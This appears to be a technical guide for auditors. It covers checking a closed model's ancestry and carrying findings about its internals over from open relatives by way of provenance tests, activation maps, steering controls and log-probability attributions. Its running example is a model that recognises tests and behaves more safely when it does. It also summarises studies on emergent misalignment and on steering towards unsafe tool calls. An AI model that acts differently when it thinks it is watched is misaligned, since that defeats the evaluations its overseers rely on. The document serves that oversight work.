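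Models can also be related through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. A distilled model can match the target's behaviour closely, but an auditor can still draw wrong conclusions from it. The two invented targets gave the same answers, one because of M and the other because of the wording. A model trained only to imitate the first target's answers could do so equally well by working like the second. Imitation may in practice produce similar internals, but it doesn't guarantee them.

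A shared architecture, or arrangement of layers, lets the auditor use the same tools on both models and compare them layer by layer. But training determines what the layers compute. Similar behaviour alone is the weakest basis for choosing a relative, since models can reach the same answers in different ways. Even models in one family don't always agree closely.

### Testing kinship from outside

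Developers don't always disclose a model's ancestry, and what they publish can be wrong. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence that the widely used open model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a different version of its dataset than the one documented. Provenance tests can check a model's ancestry using only prompts and answers.

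Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, start by sending the same short random prompts to the model under test and to a candidate parent. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue the same way. They then calculate the share of prompts on which the first tokens of the two answers match.

A match rate of 52% means little by itself, because unrelated models also agree often. The tester also measures how often the model under test matches a set of control models that are not its ancestors. For each control, a z-test gives a p-value, the probability that the candidate's match rate would exceed the control's by at least this much if the candidate were no closer to the model under test than the control is.

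Running many such tests increases the risk of a false alarm, so the tester applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten controls and an overall error limit of 5%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The tester reports that the models are related only if every p-value meets its limit.

Suppose the candidate matches on 52% of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 50%. The p-value is about 0.19, so the test finds no kinship. With 10,000 prompts and the same percentages, the p-value falls to about 0.002 and this comparison passes. The larger sample shows that the 2-point difference is real, but the candidate could be slightly more similar for reasons other than ancestry, such as overlapping training data.

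Nikolić and colleagues saw this effect when they tested over 600 models from the Hugging Face platform, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters (weights). Precision, the share of reported parents that were correct, was about 95% with up to 1,000 prompts. As they added more prompts, precision fell and recall, the share of true parent–child pairs that the test found, rose. At 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall was 80–90%. They got similar accuracy with only 500 prompts by choosing those on which candidates and controls disagreed most.

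Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls drawn at random, it fell to 55% on one of the two benchmarks and below 10% on the other, which included many specialised models. Precision also depends on how many of the tested models are truly related. In the larger benchmark, 383 of 531 models were derived from others. An auditor may be testing a closed model that descends from none of the open candidates, in which case a larger share of the positive results would be false.

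A more serious problem for auditors is that models trained separately on similar data can look as if one was derived from the other. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared two Pythia models trained independently on two versions of the same text collection. The models matched on 80% of prompts, more than the 77% match between one of them and its fine-tuned descendant. Controls matched on 49% to 65%. The token-matching test would have classified the two models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The prompts came from that collection, which may have raised the match. Still, an open and a closed model from one developer may well have been trained on similar data, so a high match rate between them would be weak evidence of shared weights.

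Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by using the order of the training data. Models memorise text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model's likelihoods should not correlate with the training order, even if it was trained on the same text. Testing for that correlation therefore gives an exact p-value. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. But the tester needs the source model's training order, which few developers publish.

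### What the 2026 methods add

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a suspect model descends from a source model by checking whether it repeats the source's mistakes. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the method selects 40 that the source answers wrongly, confidently and consistently, and on which an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. When the source was Qwen-2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned version gave the same wrong answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B did so for 10.

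Across 770 pairs of models, *Stemma* scored 0.967 AUROC and found 88% of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of unrelated ones. The 2025 token-matching test scored only 0.556 on the same pairs, close to guessing. Much of the difference arose because some models received plain text and others a chat template, which changes how an answer begins. When every model received plain text, the older test scored 0.988. Auditors of closed models usually have to use a chat format, so *Stemma* is the better choice for them. It needs internal scores only from the source model, which can be the open model. Zhang and colleagues warn that a high score is evidence that two models are related, not proof. They also count distilled models as related, so a positive result doesn't necessarily mean that the models share weights.

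Ogawa and colleagues tried to establish which model came first. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model gives to its training examples, and later descendants keep much of that increase. By comparing these probabilities across a group of models, they identified the correct parent 74% of the time when they had the actual training examples, compared with at most about 17% by chance. Their method requires a list of all the tasks used in fine-tuning and the log-likelihood of text that the tester supplies, and an outside auditor of a closed model will rarely have either.

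A positive result in any of these tests is evidence about ancestry, but it gives little evidence about how the target handles a test today. The tests use random prompts, exam questions or training text, and none measures unsafe behaviour. A developer could build a closed model from an open one, then train it heavily to behave well whether or not anyone is watching. The closed model could still share its parent's odd mistakes in exam questions, even though M no longer affected its safety. A negative result doesn't rule out descent, because heavy retraining can hide it.

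### What would count as the same mechanism

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* by Trott (2025) distinguishes five ways in which parts of two models can correspond:

- function: the parts do the same job
- development: they appear at a similar point in training
- position: they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth
- relation: they interact with other parts of the model in the same way
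- configuration: they occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights or activations

Trott's example is the induction head. An attention head is a component that determines which earlier tokens the model uses when processing the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model predict whatever followed it last time. Researchers have found induction heads in models of many sizes. These heads form at similar times in training, tend to lie at similar relative depths, and work with another head that tracks the preceding token. This is unusually strong evidence that different models share a mechanism.

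To see how far such correspondence extends in an easy case, Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of small open models made for research. The study covered four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each that differed in their random seed, which sets things such as the starting weights. At 16 points in training, Trott gave each model sentences from ten stories and measured how much of each head's attention went to the previous token.

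Strong attention to the preceding token consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. Larger models developed it slightly earlier and more strongly. The layer where the heads formed was less consistent. In the smallest models it was layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others, and across sizes there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers.

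Trott identified the heads by where their attention went, and did not test what they contributed to the model's predictions. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the heads correspond in function across seeds, which Trott considers probably the only strictly necessary kind of correspondence. Different seeds of one small model are also much more closely related than an open model and a closed product are likely to be. If a simple component can change layers between such close relatives, an auditor can't use an open relative to locate M in the target. The running example requires only that M has the same function in both models, not that its location is known.

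### gpt-oss, Gemma and Qwen

OpenAI has disclosed several links between its closed models and gpt-oss, a pair of open reasoning models with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company trained them to reason with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those it used for the closed model o3. Their tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, which are also closed. OpenAI also reused GPT-4o's filters to remove hazardous material from the training data. None of these links means that gpt-oss shares base weights with a closed model.

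The gpt-oss models behave like OpenAI's closed models in some safety tests but not in others. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the pair as comparable to the company's frontier models on internal safety benchmarks, and the model card reports results close to o4-mini's on standard tests of disallowed content and known jailbreaks. The models differed more in a test of whether a user could override the system message, which carries the operator's instructions. There, o4-mini scored 0.917, the larger gpt-oss model 0.780 and the smaller one 0.639. An auditor who uses the system message to tell a model that it is in a test should therefore check whether gpt-oss gives that message the same weight as the target does.

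The disclosed links are also getting old. They connect gpt-oss to models that OpenAI had released by August 2025, but OpenAI's *Release* page lists several closed GPT-6 models from September and October 2026. For an audit of GPT-6, the model card is evidence only that the two share a developer and perhaps some methods.

Google's description of its open Gemma models is much vaguer. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page calls them "built from the same technology that powers our Gemini models". "Technology" could refer to the architecture, the training data or the training methods, and each would support a different inference about Gemini, Google's closed family. An auditor shouldn't read the phrase as a claim of shared weights. The current generation appears to be Gemma 4. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced a version small enough for a laptop in June 2026. In December,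 *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) reported that Google had also used Gemma 4 for CellGemma, which predicts how cells respond to drugs.

Alibaba uses the name Qwen for both open and closed models, so the name alone doesn't show that two models share a base. In the *Stemma* experiments, even two open Qwen models from different generations counted as unrelated, and Zhang and colleagues included separate Qwen lineages because their similar designs make them hard to tell apart. An auditor of a closed Qwen model should look for a statement from Alibaba about that version's base. Without one, the auditor can run a provenance test against each open Qwen base model of about the same age, using the others as controls.

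### A rule for choosing

The auditor should choose the open model with the closest documented relationship to the target, and add at least two from other families, with different developers and base models. Every model chosen must be capable of the behaviour being studied, because if a model never recognises tests, or never acts unsafely in the chosen tasks, there is no effect to measure. The auditor should fix the list before running any internal experiments. Effects differed widely between open models in *PRISM*, so an auditor who could choose models after seeing the results could support almost any conclusion.

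Relatives from different families are more informative because their errors are less likely to coincide. Here a relative's error is the difference between its unsafe rate with M off and the target's. If *n* relatives have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Four fine-tuned versions of the same open model might have a correlation of 0.9, which makes them worth about 1.1 independent models. Four models from different families with a correlation of 0.3 would be worth about 2.1. (Both correlations are invented.) Different families are never fully independent, because their developers train on much of the same public text.

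If switching M off raises the unsafe rate by a similar amount in every family, the mechanism probably doesn't depend on one developer's methods, and the auditor has some reason to expect it in the target. If the effect appears only in the closest relative, the claim about the target depends entirely on how closely the two models are related, and the auditor should say so. If the effects vary widely, the auditor should report the range instead of an average and allow for the target differing from any one relative by at least that much.

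A single close relative is worth more than several distant ones when the target is a lightly fine-tuned version of an open model and the developer confirms it. The auditor should then give that model the most weight and use other model families mainly to check whether its result is unusual. The public descriptions of gpt-oss and Gemma don't establish that they are this close to GPT-6 or Gemini, so an auditor shouldn't rely on either one alone.

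## Testing whether internal findings carry over between open models

An auditor with several open relatives can check how well a finding inside one of them predicts what happens inside another, because the internals of both can be inspected. Most studies of this kind take a direction in one model's activations and use it to steer another model.

### Fitting a map between two models

A direction from one model doesn't fit another as it stands. The two models' activations may be lists of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the 500th number in one list has nothing to do with the 500th in the other. Researchers therefore fit a map. They run the same harmless texts through models A and B, record the activations *h*_A and *h*_B at one layer of each, and look for a matrix *M* and an offset *b* such that

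*h*_B ≈ *M h*_A + *b*

Ridge regression chooses the *M* and *b* that minimise

Σ ‖*h*_B − *M h*_A − *b*‖² + λ‖*M*‖²

The sum runs over the texts, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large entries in *M*, and λ sets how heavily. A map between two lists of 4,000 numbers has 16 million entries, so without the penalty it could fit a few thousand texts perfectly and still fail on new ones. If the rows of *X*_A and *X*_B hold the activations for each text, with the averages subtracted, the solution is

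*M*ᵀ = (*X*_Aᵀ*X*_A + λ*I*)⁻¹ *X*_Aᵀ*X*_B

where *I* is the identity matrix. The researchers check the map on texts they didn't use for fitting. They then carry a direction *d* from A to B by computing *Md* and rescaling it to length one. The offset drops out because a direction is the difference between two activations, and both contain the same *b*. Finally, they add or subtract the carried direction while B runs and measure whether its behaviour changes.

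*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains that probes need a different rule from steering directions. If B stores the same two numbers as A but doubles the first, the steering direction (1, 1) in A becomes (2, 1) in B. A probe that adds A's two numbers must halve B's first number to get the same score, so its weights become (0.5, 1). In general, researchers carry a probe from A to B by multiplying its weights by the transpose of the reverse map, which predicts A's activations from B's.

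### Controls of equal size

Any large push can disrupt a model. If a carried direction makes unsafe answers rarer, it may have acted on whatever produces them, or it may just have knocked the activations into a state where the model does everything differently. Researchers distinguish the two by repeating the experiment with other directions of the same size:

- a random direction
- an orthogonal direction, meaning one at right angles to the carried direction
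- a direction from the wrong layer or the wrong source model

The last of these is often the most demanding because it comes from real activations, so it pushes the model toward a state it might plausibly reach. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) calls an effect specific only if every control produces less than half the effect.

Some studies add stricter checks. *PRISM* also steers with a direction built from shuffled labels, so the label "unsafe" no longer marks the unsafe examples. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) restricts its map to a rotation, fits it on one set of concepts, and tests it on others. It also compares this map with a rotation fitted to wrongly paired concepts. Sadeghi and Becker adjust the strength of each direction until it changes the model's predictions on neutral text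 by the same amount, instead of matching directions by size. This way, no direction can appear more effective just because it disturbs the model more.

### Transfer within a family

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map between models without running any prompts, using the stored lists *u*ₜ with which a model scores each possible next token. Models in one family share a vocabulary, so they could fit a least-squares map (ridge regression without the penalty) from one model's lists to another's on 100,000 tokens. They then carried steering directions for behaviours such as sycophancy and short-sightedness from the Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the one with 8 billion. In most cases the carried direction affected the larger model's choice between two answers much as a direction found in that model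 itself did. Directions against toxic language carried over between sizes of GPT-2 with similar success. In Gemma 2, however, the lists of different-sized models had little geometry in common, so this method may not work within every family.

*PRISM* used ridge regression to map activations from the smaller model to the larger in three pairs of sibling models that call software tools. It fitted each map on 1,024 harmless inputs, then used it to transfer a direction associated with unsafe tool calls. The transferred directions raised the rate of unsafe calls by the 4 to 76 percentage points described earlier, while random directions changed it by at most 1.6 points. In Llama-3.1-70B, however, the shuffled-label control raised unsafe calls by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 for the transferred direction, so the increase in that model is weak evidence that the direction represents unsafe action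 in particular. An accurate map also didn't guarantee a large effect, since the map for Ministral-3-14B predicted activations on new inputs most accurately but its transferred direction raised unsafe calls the least.

*VERS* (2026) covers the largest jump in size, applying a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to siblings with up to 235 billion. At every size tested, steering with the direction shortened the model's reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt, but the researchers had to tune the strength separately for each model. A tool that describes the small model's activations in words and then rebuilds them from the description carried over less well than the direction. The rebuilt activations captured 63% of the variance in the small model but only 33–39% in two larger ones.

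### Transfer between families

An auditor often has no open model from the target's own family, so transfer between different developers' models matters more. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted maps in both directions between each pair of models on 12,800 neutral texts, and used the maps to transfer probes and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment.

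The carried probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. For example, if a model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, which is 0.47 above chance, a carried probe that keeps 85% of that margin has an AUROC of about 0.90. Carried steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had fixed in advance, so this gap is a tendency rather than a firm result. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which predicted activations less accurately on texts about truth and sentiment than on neutral text.

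Even within one model, the direction that worked best as a probe for truthfulness was weaker for steering. It had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the average difference in activations between true and false answers. An auditor who finds that a probe for test awareness works in several model families therefore still has to test steering separately.

Syed's results are less encouraging. The study examines emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave on unrelated prompts. Syed cites work by Wang and colleagues that found related internal features in GPT-4o. Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families on the same insecure code, then counted how many of their answers to 115 prompts contained unrequested code. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction removed between 21 and 51 of these answers. In three of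 the models, no control removed nearly as many. In Gemma, one of four random directions worked too well for a control.

Syed then tried all 12 ways of carrying a direction from one model to another. Six of them removed 13 to 46 of the answers with code, but each of the six failed at least one control. The transfer with the largest effect, from Qwen to Llama, failed all three. Without the controls, all six would have looked successful. Syed suggests that the receiving models were simply sensitive to being pushed at that layer.

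Several differences could explain why Sadeghi and Becker had more success. Syed fitted each map on just 115 prompts, which may have been too few for the map to transfer a direction accurately. Syed also used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters instead of 8 to 12 billion, and steered them at the last layer instead of near the middle. The behaviours differed too. Any model trained on large amounts of text is likely to represent sentiment, but models may differ in how they store a habit learned in brief fine-tuning. Test awareness is probably more like sentiment, since models acquire it without special fine-tuning. What a model does once it recognises a test depends more on its developer's later training.

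Most of these studies pair one layer of A with one layer of B. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead learned from data which layers correspond, in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. Across 42 ordered pairs of seven models from three families, each layer of one model corresponded to a band of neighbouring layers in the other, and forcing a one-to-one match made the map worse. The advantage over simpler maps was largest between models from different families. With the better map, a probe for false answers to trivia questions reached an average AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69 when transferred between models, compared with 0.65 to 0.66 for the next best method. A transferred intervention on refusal also had more effect. Some failures of transfer may therefore result from a poor choice of layer.

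### When the models share a base

Findings are more likely to carry over between models that share base weights. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned one Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads in each version by how strongly they pushed the model towards misalignment. The same three heads ranked in the top five in all three versions, which would almost never happen by chance. Replacing the top five heads' outputs with those of the original model cut misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical version, from 51% to 13% in the financial one and from 42% to 11% in the sports one. The shared heads were also partly interchangeable between versions. The test of generated answers used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

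A shared base isn't enough, though. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared versions of the open model Olmo-3.1-32B. The misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. When the researchers removed the insecure-code direction from the medical version, misaligned answers became more common. They attribute the difference largely to the format of the training data, since rewriting medical advice as code also made the directions less alike. An auditor rarely knows what data a closed model was later trained on, let alone its format. Even if the model is confirmed to descend from an open one, a change that reduces misalignment in an open relative could therefore increase it in the closed model.

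### Circuits differ more than directions

A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that together carry out a task. Evidence about circuits gives a much less uniform picture of language models. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models with about a billion active parameters on four tasks. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". All three models preferred the right name to the wrong one on nearly every prompt, but they relied on different attention heads:

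| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those attending to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Those attending to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Those attending to the correct name | +7 | −17 | −18 |

The numbers are changes in accuracy, in percentage points. A component can exist in several models and still have a different function in each. Trott found that previous-token heads form at similar points in training across the Pythia family, but when Xu removed them, Pythia 1B could hardly do the task and the other two models did better.

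Xu reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same main circuit with the same size of effect. This slightly overstates the differences, because on one task OLMo and OLMoE both depended most on previous-token heads, with losses of 32 and 38 points.

Even within one model, variants of the same task can have different circuits. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of four simple tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject. They found a circuit for each variant and checked whether it reproduced the model's behaviour on another variant. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in seven neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list reproduced 93%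 of the model's performance on that item but 27% on the eighth.

The same study shows that a circuit can pass the usual test and still be misleading. The researchers mixed arithmetic questions with questions about which object was in which box, then looked for a single circuit. The one they found reproduced 92% of the model's performance on arithmetic and 70% on boxes, but it combined parts of two separate circuits, each of which failed on the other's task. Similarly, an auditor who finds one circuit for "behaving safely in tests" may have merged several.

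But part of the variation between circuits is noise in the search for them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran an automatic search three times on five kinds of input. In the three Pythia models checked, 87–89% of the connections specific to one kind of input appeared in only one of the three runs. Connections common to all five kinds were much more stable, and on their own they gave the right answer 72–107% as much probability as the full circuit did. Two circuits with different connections may therefore do the same thing.

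### How a direction can transfer when a circuit does not

A sentiment direction, for example, is the difference between two averages, and many components may contribute to it. It carries over if both models represent sentiment along some direction and use it, even if they compute it differently. A circuit carries over only if corresponding components do the same work. Training on similar text encourages models to draw the same distinctions, but does little to make them divide the work among their components in the same way. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that two models of computer code had circuits for the same concepts, but the circuits were in different layers and built up differently from layer to layer. Two models are too few to show what caused the difference.

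The evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim. In the running example, one claim is that awareness of being tested (M) makes a model safer. This concerns a broad state and its effect, so steering experiments in several models are relevant. Another claim is that the target would stay safe with M off. This also depends on whether anything else restrains the model, such as a second pathway that takes over when M is off. That is a question about circuits, and the results above give an auditor little reason to assume that the relative and the target have the same backup pathways.

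### What can be carried to a closed model

An auditor can't fit any of these maps to a closed target. Ridge regression needs the target's activations for every text, and an interface doesn't return them. *PRISM* lists access to the receiving model as a requirement, and Sudakov and colleagues write that only the provider of a closed model could apply their method to it. The token lists that Lee and colleagues used for Llama 3 are part of a model's weights, so their shortcut isn't available either. The auditor can use the interface to measure how closely the relative's answers agree with the target's, but that doesn't supply the missing activations. Even with a map, the auditor couldn't steer the target.

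The auditor can carry over a prediction about behaviour, such as the running example's 25% unsafe rate for the target with M off. Prompting the target can't confirm that figure, so the auditor needs to know how often such predictions are correct in open-weight models.

### The masked-target test

In a masked-target test, an auditor treats an open model as if it were closed, makes a prediction about it, and then opens it to check. The steps are:

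1. Choose an open model as the masked target. It should differ from the relatives in the way the real target does, for instance by being newer, larger or from another developer. Ideally a colleague runs it and gives the auditor only a text interface.
2. Fix the procedure for finding M, switching it off and judging unsafe acts, including how to choose the layer and the steering strength.
3. Experiment inside the relatives, and send the masked target the same prompts that the real target will get.
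4. Write down the predicted unsafe rate with M off, with a range, before anyone opens the model.
5. Open the masked target, find M by the fixed procedure, switch it off and measure the rate. Repeat with random, orthogonal and wrong-layer directions.
6. Record the error. Compare it with the error of a simple guess that uses no internal evidence, such as the masked target's unsafe rate on deployment-like prompts.
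7. Repeat with other models as the masked target.

Step 2 matters more than it may seem. *PRISM* wasn't a masked-target test, since its researchers used the larger models' activations and tuned the strengths on them, but its results show how the choice of direction can decide whether a prediction succeeds. Suppose that an auditor had used the effect in each smaller model to predict the effect in its larger sibling:

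| Larger model | Effect in smaller sibling | Effect of carried direction | Effect of larger model's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +76.5 | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral-3-14B | +6.3 | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +19.7 | +27.5 | +76.8 |

The numbers are changes in the rate of unsafe tool calls, in percentage points. The predictions are off by at most 8 points when judged by the carried direction, but two of the three are off by more than 55 when judged by a direction found afresh in the larger model. For Qwen, the fresh direction may be a bad one, because the model made so few unsafe calls that there was little data to estimate it from. For Llama, the fresh direction was also applied at twice the strength. An auditor could make the method look either good or useless by choosing between the last two columns after seeing them.

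The auditor also has to say whether they are predicting the rate of unsafe calls or the change in that rate. The carried direction raised the rate from 54% to 73% in the smaller Llama model and from 4% to 32% in the larger. Predicting from one model to the other would have gotten the change roughly right but the resulting rate wrong by about 40 points. The safety claim in the running example is about the rate. Huitfeldt and colleagues draw the same distinction in medicine.

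### What the error says about a more capable model

Suppose an auditor masks five models from different families, and the worst prediction is 9 points too low. If the closed target were a sixth draw from the same pool, its error would be equally likely to hold any rank among the six, so it would have a one in six chance of exceeding 9 points. With *n* masked targets the chance is 1/(*n* + 1), so reducing it to 5% takes 19 masked targets. Several models from one family don't count as separate draws. An error of 9 points would also be too large to support the 30% ceiling on the target's unsafe rate with M off.

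This calculation assumes that the closed target resembles the masked models. A more capable target may not, because it may recognise tests that no open model recognises or have had safety training that no open model has had. Even successive versions of one model can react very differently, as Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 did to the benchmark line in peralice's honeypot. An auditor who predicted the newer model's reaction from the older one's would have missed most of it.

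The auditor can check whether errors grow with the gap in capability by always predicting newer or larger models from older or smaller ones. If they do, the range for the closed target has to be wider than any in the masked tests. If they don't, the auditor has some reason to trust the method slightly beyond the most capable open model, though how far beyond is a matter of judgement. A large error is easier to interpret, because a method that can't predict one open model from another gives no grounds for confidence about a closed one.

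## Measuring agreement with the closed model through its interface

A masked-target test measures how well an auditor can predict one open model from others, but it doesn't involve the closed target. The auditor can compare an open relative with the target directly by sending both the same prompts. Chlenski and colleagues developed a way to measure whether two models give the same answers and whether the same parts of the prompt drive those answers.

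The researchers compared eleven models from four families. They ran five open models themselves: Llama 3.1 8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They reached the other six through interfaces: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of those Llama models, so only three of the six are closed.

Most of the results come from BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions. Each prompt consists of an instruction to answer only "true" or "false", a passage from Wikipedia, and a question about the passage.

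### What two log-probabilities reveal

The log-odds of "true" against "false" depend only on the model's final internal state *z* and the stored lists *u* for the two tokens, because the constant C in both log-probabilities cancels:

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = *z*·(*u*_true − *u*_false) = *z*·*v*

The log-odds ℓ therefore equal the projection of *z* onto *v*, multiplied by the length of *v*, which is fixed for a given model.

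Now suppose the auditor deletes a sentence from the prompt, which changes the final state from *z* to *z*′. With Δ*z* = *z* − *z*′, the log-odds fall by

Δℓ = Δ*z*·*v* = ‖Δ*z*‖ ‖*v*‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between Δ*z* and *v*. This drop is the sentence's attribution. A deletion can change the state a great deal and still have an attribution of zero, if the change is at right angles to *v*. The interface gives the auditor Δℓ, but not the size of the change or its angle.

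These equations are exact for one pair of tokens. But a model may also write "True" or "TRUE", so Chlenski and colleagues summed the probabilities of nine variants of each label, which makes the geometry approximate.

### Four measures of agreement

Each measure compares two lists of numbers, one from the open relative and one from the target:

| Measure | From the relative | From the target |
|---|---|---|
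| Prediction fidelity | log-odds for each prompt | log-odds for each prompt |
| Attribution fidelity | attribution of each deleted part | attribution of each deleted part |
| Mechanistic fidelity | an internal measurement for each part | the same internal measurement |
| Cross-level fidelity | an internal measurement for each part | attribution of each deleted part |

The internal measurements are the model's attention to each part of the prompt, the size of Δ*z*, and the alignment of Δ*z* with *v* (cos θ). Measuring mechanistic fidelity requires access to the internals of both models. The other three measures need only log-probabilities from the target.

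The score is r², the squared correlation between the two lists, which is the share of the variation in one list explained by a linear function of the other. If a linear map between the models' final states also matched their "true"–"false" directions, the two lists of log-odds would be proportional and r² would be 1. A low r² therefore rules out a close match of this kind, though the models could still be similar in looser ways.

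### A prompt worked through

For example, an auditor could write a prompt with an invented three-sentence passage and the question "Can people cross Lake Aster by boat in July?" The auditor sends the full prompt to both models, then sends it three more times, each time leaving out a different sentence of the passage.

| Sentence deleted | Relative's log-odds | Attribution | Target's log-odds | Attribution |
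|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | | 5.0 | |
| Lake Aster lies in the north of the country. | 3.8 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Ferries cross it from May to September. | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| Every July, day-trippers sail across to a music festival. | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Given the full prompt, the relative answers "true" with 98% probability and the target with 99%. But the relative's answer depends mostly on the ferry timetable, and the target's on the festival. The r² between the two lists of attributions is only 0.04.

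Chlenski and colleagues also deleted parts of the instruction and the question, and calculated a single r² over the deletions from all the prompts. A prompt with *N* parts takes *N* + 1 calls. BoolQ has 27,516 parts, so the whole test takes about 31,000 calls per model.

Deleting one sentence at a time can miss evidence that appears more than once in the passage. If either the timetable or the festival were enough by itself, removing just one would hardly change the log-odds, and both sentences would look unimportant.

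### Results on BoolQ

Across the 55 pairs formed by the eleven models, the median r² was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions, so the models were more alike in their answers than in which parts of the prompt affected those answers. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the median for attributions to 0.168. An open relative is therefore likely to be of little help to an auditor who wants to know whether one word, such as "benchmark", triggers a reaction in the target.

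Some of the 0.451 would arise between almost any two models, because deleting the question, for example, pushes almost any model away from the answer it gave. The researchers estimated this effect by shuffling one model's attributions among parts with the same role and position, taken from prompts with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. The r² after shuffling, called the noise floor, was 0.175. For passage sentences alone, the floor was 0.017 and the observed r² was 0.404, so the 0.404 is a cleaner measure of agreement about content.

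Noise also limits how much agreement can be measured, because hosted models can return slightly different log-probabilities for the same prompt. Between repeated runs, GPT-4o's attributions had a correlation of 0.953 and GPT-4.1's had 0.958. The r² between these two models therefore can't exceed the product of those correlations, 0.913, and every other pair had a higher limit. Adjusting for these limits raises the median r² only from 0.451 to 0.455, so noise explains almost none of the disagreement.

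Attributions agreed only slightly more within model families (median 0.489) than between them (0.439), and predictions agreed about equally in both cases. The comparison closest to an auditor's was between open and hosted models, where median agreement was 0.669 for predictions and 0.404 for attributions.

### Internal measurements were poor guides

The open models attended to much the same parts of the prompt, with a median r² of 0.904. Yet attention in one model explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. Attention has no sign, so it can't show whether a sentence pushes the answer towards "true" or "false". It predicted the size of the effect somewhat better, with an r² of about 0.20, partly because models attend strongly to the question and deleting the question has a large effect.

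The models also seemed to agree about how much each deletion changed the final state (0.843), but agreement was still 0.681 after shuffling among parts with the same role and position, because deleting an instruction changes every model's state a lot. For passage sentences the figure was 0.599. Agreement on alignment was much lower, at 0.201.

Chlenski and colleagues call this pattern an "access-validity inversion" because measurements that require opening a model were less informative about another model's attributions than deletion tests that need only log-probabilities. The name is too sweeping, though, since for passage sentences, the size of the change in an open model's state accounted for 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. An auditor could use that change to find influential sentences, but not to determine the direction of their influence.

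High agreement on an internal measurement is poor evidence that two models work alike. An auditor who finds that two open models attend to the same line of a honeypot prompt has learned little about whether that line affects either model's behavior.

### When both models are right

The gap between predictions and attributions depends heavily on which prompts are included:

| Prompts | Predictions | Attributions | Pairs with higher r² for predictions |
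|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

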